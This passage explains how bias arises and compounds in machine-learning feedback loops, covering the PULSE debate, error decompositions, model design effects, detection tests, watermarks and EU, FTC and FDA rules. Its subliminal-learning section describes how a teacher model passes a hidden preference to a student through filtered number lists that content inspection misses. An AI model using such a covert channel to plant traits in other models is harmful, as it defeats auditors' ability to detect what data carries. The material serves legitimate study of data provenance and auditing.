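Marin-Llobet and colleagues write that the hiring results close a "vicious loop", because biased decisions flow back into the data for the next model. They cite no study that followed such decisions into a trained model. In the face experiment, the researchers trained one network on human answers and measured its effect on new people, but did not train a second network on those people's answers. The GPT-4o case covers the step from people's ratings to a model, and the goblin case covers the step from one model's text to another model. Neither case includes a measurement of whether users' own judgement had changed first.

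In hiring, the missing step would depend on what the employer records. A model trained on which applicants were hired would learn the bias directly from those decisions. A model trained on how well employees performed might correct the bias for those hired, but not for applicants the biased advice had excluded.

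## Can bias be traced to the data or the model separately?

When a biased model advises an employer and the next model is trained on the employer's hiring records, an auditor could attribute the bias to the records, the model's design or the employer. Each diagnosis requires a different fix, usually by a different person.

### The PULSE dispute

A well-known Twitter argument about this question began in June 2020, after PULSE, a program that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one, produced a white face from a pixelated photo of Barack Obama. Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". PULSE relied on a network trained mainly on pictures of white people, and LeCun predicted that the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on a Senegalese dataset. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You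 can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The Gradient, an online AI magazine, collected the main posts.

LeCun replied that he was "absolutely *not*" reducing bias to the data. He listed five causes of societal bias in machine learning: the data, the features, the architecture, the training objective, and how people deploy the system. He claimed only that data had become the main source. Engineers used to design features by hand, whereas neural networks learn their own from raw inputs, and he didn't think that choosing one standard architecture over another would favour particular kinds of people. He preferred to address bias by showing the network equal numbers of examples from each category during training.

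Alex Rubinsteyn pointed out that this remedy is itself an algorithmic choice, since it changes how the model learns and leaves the dataset unchanged. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that the objective matters too. Suppose a blurred picture could show any of 100 people, 70 with a skin tone of 2 on a ten-point scale and 30 with a tone of 8. A program that minimises the average squared error would draw the mean tone, 3.8, while one that minimises the average absolute error would draw the median, 2. El Mhamdi expected the median to produce more Black faces, but in this example it ignores the minority entirely. His general point still holds, because changing the objective produces a different face from the same data.

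PULSE's developers also blamed unbalanced training data. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that when they retrained the system on a more diverse dataset, its accuracy with respect to race still ranged from 79% to 90%. The more diverse data did not make the system equally accurate for everyone, although the new dataset may also have been unbalanced.

Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, argued against relying on data alone: "Algorithms are not impartial, and some design choices are better than others." Her argument is partly practical. To repair a dataset, developers must know in advance which sensitive attributes lead to harm and have reliable labels for them. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises these two conditions and adds that developers can rarely meet them. Changing a model's design may be less work than collecting comprehensive data.

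A third view is that bias can also come from the institution that uses the data and model. The computer scientist Deborah Raji argued this in a Twitter thread, which Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what 'algorithmic bias' is (… and what it is not)* summarises. In one of its examples, judges in Kentucky more often overrode recommendations to grant bail when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white. Suppose that a tool recommends bail for 60 of every 100 defendants in each group, and judges overrule those recommendations 10% of the time for white defendants and 30% of the time for Black ones. Then 54 of every 100 white defendants get bail, compared with 42 of every 100 Black defendants. This gap comes from the judges' decisions, so retraining the tool would not address its cause.

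### Splitting a gap into noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer the most precise way to separate some of these causes. They start from a gap between two groups' error rates. Imagine that a developer could draw many training sets of the same size from the same population and train a model on each. A group's average error then has three parts:

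- Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make, because the recorded facts don't fully determine the outcome.
- Model bias is the error that the typical model adds by departing from that best rule. ("Bias" has its statistical meaning here, which has nothing to do with prejudice.)
- Variance is the error that individual models add by departing from the typical one, depending on which examples were in their training sets.

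Suppose that a model is wrong about 30% of people in group A and 18% in group B.

| Part of the error | Group A | Group B | Difference | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | More informative features |
| Model bias | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | A better class of model |
| Variance | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 | More examples |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 | |

Variance accounts for 0.09 of the 0.12 gap, so the developer should first collect more examples from group A. If group A has 250 examples and variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, it would need 1,000 in total to match group B's variance. A more flexible model might close the remaining 0.03, but it could also raise the variance for a group with few examples.

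If the groups differed in noise, the developer could close the gap only by giving the model more information or accepting worse predictions than the best rule would make, as Chen and colleagues prove.

They also ran experiments that kept the learning algorithm the same and changed the data. One used census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the number of training examples from 1,000 to 10,000 reduced the gap between men and women in false negatives (high earners whom the model missed) by 40%. Extrapolating from the results, they estimated that even with unlimited data, gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and about 8 points in false positives would remain.

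Missing information may explain some of the remaining gap. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of the women and 46% of the men. Chen and colleagues suggest recording managers' jobs in more detail. By contrast, for a model predicting ratings from the text of book reviews, they estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could remove the gap.

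### Limits of the decomposition

A developer can estimate variance by retraining on random subsamples. Noise and model bias are harder to measure because both depend on the best possible rule, which is usually unknown, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out.

The parts also affect each other when the model makes yes-or-no predictions. Suppose 70% of applicants with a certain credit record repay. The best rule predicts repayment for all of them and is wrong 30% of the time. If only 80% of possible training sets lead to that prediction, the error rate rises to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 38%. Chen and colleagues' formula splits this into 20 points of variance and 18 of noise, so the noise term has fallen from 30 points even though the applicants are the same. This problem doesn't arise with squared error, the usual measure for numerical predictions.

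More seriously, the method treats the recorded labels as correct. If a debt collector reports one group's late payments more strictly, a lender's model trained to predict those reports will look accurate for both groups. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude the origin of the data and historical bias in the labels.

### Same data, different models

Other researchers have kept the training data fixed and changed the model. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) studied pruning, which deletes many of a network's weights so that it can run on devices such as phones. The networks learned to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities. Deleting 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the error rate rose more for older people (from 5.7% to 7.8%) than for young people (from 5.2% to 6.2%).

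Compression changed who was misclassified, but which gender it harmed more depends on the kind of error, so the results are more mixed than the paper's headline comparison suggests. False positives rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women, relative to where they started. Both rates were low, going from about 0.9% to 1.4% for men and from 4.1% to 4.4% for women. The pruned networks also failed to recognise more blond women, with misses rising from 19% to 27%. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both genders.

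Models with the same overall accuracy can also distribute their mistakes differently across groups. Suppose two models each make 10 mistakes on the same 100 people, 80 from a large group and 20 from a small one. The first makes 8 mistakes in the large group and 2 in the small one, so both error rates are 10%. The second makes 4 in the large group and 6 in the small one, so the error rates are 5% and 30%. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy has no reason to prefer either model. In the pruning experiment, deleting half the weights left average accuracy at 94.81%, slightly above the original, but changed the networks' most common answer for 638 pictures. Hooker and colleagues found that pictures on which compressed and uncompressed networks disagreed were more likely to show attributes rare in the training data.

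Privacy protection can have a similar effect. Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example, usually by capping each example's influence on the model and adding random noise during training. Suppose that 90 examples from a large group each push a weight up by 0.5, while 10 from a badly served small group each push it down by 5. The net push is 5 down, in the small group's favour. If each example's push is capped at 1, the net push becomes 35 up. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) found that a gender classifier trained with differential privacy was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and that the gap was larger than without the privacy protection.

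In their study of inverted pictures, Hall and colleagues also varied the size of the network and the length of training. Medium-sized networks amplified the bias least. The researchers suspect that small networks depended on the inversion, while large ones used it as an extra clue to make their predictions more confident. Amplification was strongest early in training, before the network had learned to recognise the objects, so stopping too soon would produce a more biased model from the same data. A penalty on large weights gave the highest accuracy at a strength of 0.00019 but the least amplification at 0.00052.

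These patterns may not hold for other tasks. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) also predicts that such a penalty may have a best strength, but it found that larger models were less biased on coloured digits.

Hall and colleagues' networks added no bias when the data had no skew, so the bias in their experiment came from the data, and the networks' design determined how much they added to it. This fits both LeCun's claim that data were the primary source of bias and Hooker's claim that design affects how much harm results.

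Marin-Llobet and colleagues go further and argue that models can produce biases that were not in their training data. They cite a study by Wu and colleagues, in which language models came to favour some social groups over others in selection tasks, even though the groups were new and the researchers controlled the candidates' quality. The training data can't have contained opinions about those groups, though the models may have learned a general habit of stereotyping from it.

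### Subliminal learning

All these experiments assume that researchers can tell which biases are in a dataset. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case where this is very difficult. They called it subliminal learning, because a language model picked up a preference from data that seemed to have nothing to do with it. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue short lists of numbers.
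2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They train a "student" on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. The student starts as a copy of the same base model as the teacher.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports a later version of the experiment. Students trained on 25,800 lists using a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that restricts how training can change the model, named the cat in up to 87% of their answers. When training on the same lists could change all the weights, the figure was 3%.

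Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was a by-product of such adapters (LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation), after finding that it was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when training changed all the weights. But they had used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, for every adapter size. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each size, the effect was strongest with the smallest adapters. Training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly once there were 500,000 different lists, so the effect does not require adapters.

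Nief and colleagues' other main finding, that context matters, doesn't depend on that dispute. In one test, a student chose the wolf 50.4% of the time when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training examples. Without that instruction, the rate was only 12.9%, compared with 8.9% before training. An auditor who left out the instruction could miss most of the effect.

Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why a shared base model helps. If teacher and student start with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's moved. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much the two models need to have in common. The study used small language models with the same design and pretraining text, and compared each student with control students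 trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

| What teacher and student shared | Students that exceeded every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The order of the text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

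The increase is in the probability that the student gives to the teacher's favourite animal. Some preference passed even between models with different designs, so a shared base model isn't necessary, but the effect was usually weak without one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a compatible explanation, that the lists carry the preference mostly through features of the teacher's internal workings that other models don't share.

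Whether a preference passes from teacher to student also depends on how the student is trained. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, which contain much more information than lists of numbers. With this method, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and students did not consistently learn more from a teacher built on their own base model.

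The frequency of each number in the lists can sometimes transmit part of the preference. In another test, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had about the same frequencies. Students in one family of small models still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but those in a second family acquired only 5% to 36%. Comparing number frequencies could therefore distinguish these lists from ordinary ones, but it wouldn't show that the teacher preferred cats.

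Most of these experiments used small models and harmless preferences, so political or racial prejudice might not spread as easily. But they show that a dataset's effect can depend heavily on the model trained on it. A developer who builds every version from the same base model and trains it on the previous version's output creates the conditions in which preferences spread most easily. Restarting from that base model each time limited some other biases, but it would keep these conditions in place.

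Tang and colleagues also compared teachers and students from different stages of pretraining. The strength of the transferred preference was roughly a teacher factor multiplied by a student factor, with an adjustment for how close the two stages were. Because the factors multiply, the effect can't be divided neatly between data and model. If the teacher factor rises from 2 to 8 and the student factor from 1 to 5, the effect rises from 2 points to 40. Changing only the teacher would add 6 points, and changing only the student would add 8. The other 24 points of the increase appear only when both change.

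### What a feedback loop hides

A feedback loop makes bias even harder to trace, because an earlier model may have shaped the data that an auditor now treats as given. In the table of errors, group A had more variance because it had only 250 examples, while group B had 1,000. Suppose that each example is one current user, that 50 people from each group join every round, and that under an earlier model 95% of group B but only 80% of group A stayed each round. At these rates, which match the example of users leaving a product, the groups settle at 1,000 and 250 users. If 95% of both groups had stayed, group A would also have 1,000 users, and the gap would be 0.09 smaller.

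A different history could produce the same training data. Suppose the earlier model kept 95% of the users in each group every round, but only 12.5 people from group A tried the product per round. Group A again settles at 250 users and the decomposition is identical, yet the earlier model caused none of the gap. To tell the two histories apart, the developer needs records of who joined and who left, which a training set doesn't normally contain.

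More examples from group A would reduce the gap whether people had left because of errors or few had ever joined. In the first case, a better model would keep more of them, and the developer would go on receiving their data. In the second, the developer would have to recruit more users or keep buying data.

Noise and model bias can also result from earlier decisions. When a lender rejects most applicants from one group, those applicants' credit files stay short, and the next model has less information to distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. Similarly, a company that chooses a model by its average error on current users will favour the groups that stayed.

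The decomposition can be most misleading when predictions change outcomes. In the earlier example of a bank whose high risk scores led to higher interest, the default rate rose from 10% to 20%. Suppose this happens only in group A, while group B's rate stays at 10%. If the recorded facts can't distinguish borrowers within each group, the best yes-or-no prediction is that everyone will repay, which is wrong for 20% of group A and 10% of group B. The decomposition would count the whole 10-point gap as noise, which supposedly doesn't depend on the choice of model, even though the bank's model caused it.

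The decomposition can help a developer decide how to reduce a gap now, but it can't show what caused the gap. Chen and colleagues did not design it to find causes, and they warn that collecting more data to improve a model could start a feedback loop.

### Who is responsible?

A causal analysis doesn't settle who is responsible for a bias. During the PULSE dispute, the computer scientist Charles Isbell objected that blaming data moves responsibility away from the designer. In *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence*, an interview study, one developer admitted to using biased datasets but explained that "we're using the data we can get". Some developers and entrepreneurs in the study thought they had no duty to correct a bias they hadn't intended.

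More than one party can be responsible for the same harm. A developer who inherits a skewed dataset did not create the skew but chose to train a model on it, and is often best placed to measure the effect before release. A court that overrides a tool unevenly is responsible for its own decisions even if the tool is faultless. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compare AI developers to a manufacturer of mouldy drywall, who shares liability with the builder who installed it.

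### When the two can be separated

Separating the effects of data and model is reasonable for a limited question, such as why one version of a model has a larger error gap than another. If the labels are trustworthy and the test cases don't depend on either version's decisions, the developer can train each version's design on each version's dataset and compare the error gaps of the four resulting models.

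| Size of the gap | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 12 points | 8 points |
| New design, if the effects are separate | 9 points | 5 points |
| New design, if the effects interact | 11 points | 1 point |

If the data and the model design have separate effects, the new data reduce the gap by 4 points under either design, and the new design reduces it by 3 points with either dataset, so it makes sense to say how much each contributed. If the effects interact, the new data reduce the gap by 4 points under the old design and 10 under the new one, so any single figure for the data's contribution would be arbitrary. Subliminal learning is an extreme case of this interaction, since the same lists of numbers had almost no effect under one training method and a very large effect under another.

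This test covers only one generation, so the effects may be linked even when they look separate. If the old design drove away some of the people missing from the old data, the damage will appear in the test as an effect of the data. To measure it as an effect of the design, the developer would have to deploy the two designs to separate groups of users and collect data from each group separately.

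## How can a harmful loop be detected and stopped, and who must do it?

To separate a model's effects from everything else in its data, a developer needs some cases that the model did not influence. Routine tests rarely include such cases, because developers usually test a new version on recent records kept out of training. Pagan and colleagues point out that a system's decisions can change those records as well as the training data.

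### How accuracy can rise while a loop does damage

Imagine a job site whose model tags CVs as suited to technical or other work. Some users accept the suggested tag without checking it, and the rest choose the correct one themselves. All the tags, including the accepted mistakes, go into the next training set. Group A makes up 80% of users and group B 20%. The company tests each version of the model on the tags collected while that version was in use. It also has a reference set of CVs from both groups, tagged by people who never saw the model's suggestions.

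| Version | Tags accepted unchecked | Accuracy on new tags | Reference set, group A | Reference set, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 94.6% | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| 2 | 65% | 96.2% | 91% | 82% | 9 points |
| 3 | 80% | 97.8% | 92% | 78% | 14 points |

The company's usual test always counts an accepted tag as correct, because the tag is a copy of the model's answer. For version 3, 80 of every 100 tags are accepted copies and the model is right on about 89.2% of the other 20, which gives a score of 97.8%. The model's real accuracy across all users is 89.2% for every version, because the gains for group A cancel the losses for group B. The test score has risen three points, while the gap between the groups has more than tripled.

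A real improvement in accuracy can also hide a loop. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiment with pictures of animals and vehicles, the models became more accurate because they had more data, but they also labelled more and more pictures as dogs.

### Four tests

A fixed reference set with human labels shows whether a model is drifting away from human judgement. It must include enough examples from the smallest group that matters to measure the model's accuracy on that group. With 200 CVs from group B, the company would know that group's accuracy only to within about 5 percentage points, so it could miss the first drop from 86% to 82%. With 1,000 CVs, the margin is about 2.4 points. The set must also stay out of the training data. Because it goes out of date as jobs and CVs change, the company can add new human-labelled CVs every year and report the results for old and new ones separately. If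 the labellers share a prejudice, the reference set will contain it too.

A reference set is less useful when predictions change outcomes, because the model may have partly caused even a carefully recorded outcome. In that case, the developer can handle a random share of cases without the model. In the earlier example, a bank's risk scores raised interest rates and 20% of borrowers defaulted. If the bank gave 1,000 randomly chosen borrowers terms that did not depend on their scores, about 100 would default instead of 200, and the difference would be the model's effect. Random selection also helps a lender learn about people it would normally reject, as with the exploring policies described earlier.

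The comparison fails if the model influences the cases it isn't supposed to handle, as may have happened in the Los Angeles policing trial. Withholding a model that saves lives may also be unethical. A hospital that can't introduce a warning system everywhere at once could introduce it to wards in random order and use the wards still waiting as the comparison.

A third option is to train a second model with the same design on real data only and compare the two. Wang, Cai and colleagues did this in their study of political slant. Both models need the same amount of data, because otherwise the effect of a smaller dataset could be mistaken for an effect of the synthetic text. For the largest language models a second training run is very expensive, so developers may have to test smaller ones and hope that the result also holds for the larger ones. The test also misses loops in which a model's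 effects are recorded as real data, such as a loan default caused by a high interest rate or a crime that officers recorded because a model had sent them there.

Finally, developers can track measures for each group from one generation to the next. The choice of measure is important because opposite changes can cancel out. In the photo experiment with activities, predictions shifted towards women for some activities and towards men for others, so an auditor who looked only at the share of women across all activities could have missed much of the change. Earlier research that Taori and Hashimoto cite had found the same kind of skew after a single round of training. Women made up 67% of the people in the cooking pictures, but a model labelled 84% of the people in those pictures as women.

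Developers should also record each group's error rate, because a smaller gap between groups isn't always an improvement. They should track the number of active users in each group too, because the model's errors on people who leave disappear from recent records.

### Keeping track of where data came from

All four tests are easier if developers record the origin of their data when they collect it. For each example, a useful record would include the source, the date, who or what supplied the label, and which version of the model was in use. For selective labels, it would also include the chance that the system would choose that case. The job site would need only one extra field, to record whether the user had accepted a suggestion. It could then measure accuracy on the tags that users chose themselves and get 89.2% instead of 97.8%, assuming these users' CVs were typical.

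Such records are hard to reconstruct later, and a page copied from the web rarely shows whether a model wrote it. Even a company tracing its own models' text can be too late, as OpenAI was with the goblins. Inspecting the content is unlikely to catch a preference that passes through lists of numbers, as in subliminal learning. A developer with a record that a particular model wrote the lists would at least have some warning.

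### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that a model adds to its output so that software can recognise the output later. In an early use, Google watermarked its own machine translations.

One common method of watermarking a model's text uses a secret key to divide the possible words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. In 200 words of human text, about 100 would come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of about 7. If a model's text has 140, that is almost six standard deviations above the average and very unlikely to be chance. But if someone rewrites three quarters of the words, the count falls to about 110, and roughly one human text in twelve would score that high.

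A company can use this method to keep its own models' unedited text out of its next training set, which was Google's aim. But it can't recognise another company's watermark without the key or a shared detector. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can also usually turn the watermark off.

### Filters and old archives

AI-text detectors don't need the cooperation of whoever ran the model, but their error rates vary by language and type of site. The best evidence comes from a study of web pages by Visokay and colleagues, who evaluated five detectors and used two, Binoculars and an open version of Pangram, for their main estimates. Binoculars caught only 15% of non-English AI text, so the researchers ran it only on English pages. The open version of Pangram raised fewer false alarms than Binoculars on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites. Combining detectors may not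 help much, because a commercial version of Pangram made errors so similar to the open version's that the researchers did not treat it as an independent check.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much a filter would reduce the share of AI text in a training set. About 328 of every 1,000 English pages contain AI text. A filter that catches 72% of them and wrongly removes 4.5% of human pages would leave 92 AI pages and 642 human ones, so the AI share would fall from 33% to about 12.5%. In practice it would probably fall less, because the 72% comes from texts written entirely by a model and many pages are only partly AI-written. In other languages, 17% of pages contain AI text. A detector that catches 15% of those pages would lower the share only to about 15%, even with no false alarms.

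A filter can also add its own bias to a dataset. A developer who removed every page flagged by the main detector would lose more than a quarter of the human-written pages that mix English with another language. The developer could find such problems in advance by running the filter on pages from before 2022, as Visokay and colleagues did to measure false alarms, and then loosen it for the kinds of pages it wrongly flags most often.

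Old pages are the safest source of human text, but they don't cover recent events and they contain the prejudices of their time. They also include some machine-written text, since Google was worried about its machine translations long before ChatGPT existed.

The table compares these controls with the remedies from earlier sections.

| Remedy | Where it acts | Main cost | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
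| Random exploration with weighting | Which cases enter the records | Bad loans, wasted patrols or risks to people | Outcomes that people record inaccurately |
| More human labels | Labels | Staff time | Prejudices that the labellers share |
| Sampling labels in proportion to the data | The model's own labels | More individual mistakes | A skew already in the data |
| Balanced batches (STAR) | The mix of training examples | Sometimes accuracy | Wrong labels |
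| Training for the worst-served group | The training objective | Some quality for the majority, and more weight on spam | The absence of a group that has left completely |
| Keeping the original data | The training set | Slower adaptation to change | A consistent bias, which it only slows |
| Reward-based choice of generated text | Which outputs enter training | Extra generation, and human text for comparison | Bias in the reward itself |
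| Records of data origin | Data collection | Record-keeping by everyone who handles the data | Material that arrives without records |
| Watermarks | Model output | A small restriction on word choice | Rewritten text and unmarked models |
| AI-text filters | Collected text | Lost human writing | AI text that the detector misses |
| Archives from before generative AI | The training set | Outdated information | Old prejudices and missing languages |

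### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules specifically about feedback loops in high-risk systems. These systems include those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or assess claims for public benefits, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and fewer fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

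Under the current rules on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers must keep track of how they collected their data and where it came from. They must check training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm people's safety or rights or lead to illegal discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". They must also take measures against any biases they find. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

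According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, Article 15(4) covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they go on the market or into service. Providers must design these systems to eliminate the risk of biased outputs affecting later inputs, or reduce it "as far as possible", and must address any loops that remain.

It is less clear how Article 15(4) applies to a lender that trains a new version every three months. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets Article 15(4) as a rule about online learning, where a model updates continually as data arrive. A model that stays fixed after training can still change the world around it and become less accurate. The paper argues that the provider may then have to deal with the loop under Article 15(1), which requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the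 system's lifecycle.

In the student thesis *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) argues that Article 10 is mainly suited to preventing bias before deployment. For example, the Act defines testing data as data for confirming a system's performance before it goes on the market. She also criticises "as far as possible" in Article 15(4) as too vague. A provider could report that it had reduced a loop, but the Act doesn't specify how much reduction is enough or over how many generations to measure it.

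None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to the following dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules

Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Whether a system stays exempt could therefore depend on whether retraining the same design on new data counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The self-learning system that the Dutch tax authorities introduced in 2013 to look for fraud in childcare benefits shows the harm that is possible. Deman describes how it treated foreign nationality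 as a sign of risk, and how the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families.

The amendment also makes it easier to test for group disparities. European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, which developers often need to compare groups. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. It gives the same permission to deployers and to developers of other AI systems and models, but doesn't require them to look for bias.

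The rule requires developers to delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This condition is poorly suited to feedback loops, because a corrected bias can return. Deman objected to the same condition in an earlier version of the rule, arguing that monitoring for bias is continuous and that it is hard to say when a bias has been corrected. A company that fixed the gap in version 1 and deleted its ethnicity data would have to collect the data again to check whether the gap had returned by version 3.

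Article 10 assumes that a provider can examine a dataset for bias in advance, separately from the model. This is reasonable for missing groups or bad labels, but not for subliminal learning, where the effect of the data depends on which model is trained on it. Article 15(4) does not depend on that assumption, because it regulates how a system's outputs influence its future inputs.

### Deleting models in the United States

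The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, has sometimes ordered companies to delete whole models. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), it first did this in 2019 in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had illegally collected data from Facebook users. The company had to delete any algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from those data. In January 2021, the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to a similar settlement and had 90 days to comply.

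Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that algorithms are products of their training data, so removing only the data would leave part of the data's influence behind. This reasoning treats data and model as inseparable once training is over, which is almost the opposite of the assumption in Article 10.

Deletion makes sense when a company should never have had the data, but it is a poor remedy for most feedback loops. A lender usually collects repayment records lawfully, so a deletion order would not apply. Even if the lender had to delete its model, it would train the replacement on the same records, which contain no outcomes for the people the old model rejected.

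The FTC may also be moving away from this remedy. In March 2026 it announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its owner, Match, over allegations that OkCupid had given another company access to nearly three million users' photos. The settlement would bar both companies from misleading people about how they handle personal data. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai, which received the photos, deleted them and the facial-recognition models it had trained on them, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. At a conference in March, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, took this as a sign that the agency might stop using them.

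### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for models that will change after approval. A company that applies to sell a medical device with AI can include a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that continues to learn doesn't need a new assessment for changes that its provider specified at the first one.

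This approach doesn't require anyone to work out how much of a bias comes from the data and how much from the model, because the tests in the plan apply to the retrained device as a whole. But it assumes that the company can foresee how the device will change and that the tests will catch any harm. In the earlier radiotherapy example, the AUC rose because more patients died. A plan that accepted any new version with a higher AUC on recent records could therefore allow one trained on data that reflected the harm. A safer plan would specify test data from patients whose treatment did not depend on the model.

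### What the rules leave uncovered

These rules mostly don't cover text that passes from one company's model into another's training set. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that the Act has no equivalent of Article 15's robustness rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Article 15 applies only when such a model is part of a high-risk system. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, but a summary doesn't show whether a bias came from another company's output. An FTC deletion order would not normally apply either, because a web page is not unlawfully obtained data just because a model wrote it.

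The EU's rules on marking AI content could help indirectly. Companies whose systems generate text, pictures, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form. For systems on the market before 2 August 2026, the amended Act set a compliance deadline of 2 December 2026. However, this duty applies to the company that supplies the generator and does not require other developers to check for the marks before training. A mark may also be lost when someone copies or edits the text.

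Deletion has a similar gap. If Clarifai's models had labelled pictures for another company, deleting the models would not have removed those labels from that company's data. The high-risk rules also exclude many consumer products, including most recommenders. Deman gives content moderation as an example.

Even a company that has a duty to act may not have the records it needs. A company that sells a credit-scoring model may never learn which applicants its customers rejected or what interest the others paid. Loops can also run between products, as in Vaid and colleagues' simulation of separate models that predict kidney injury and death. If two companies had supplied those models, the maker of the second could have tested its own product carefully and still not known why it was getting worse.
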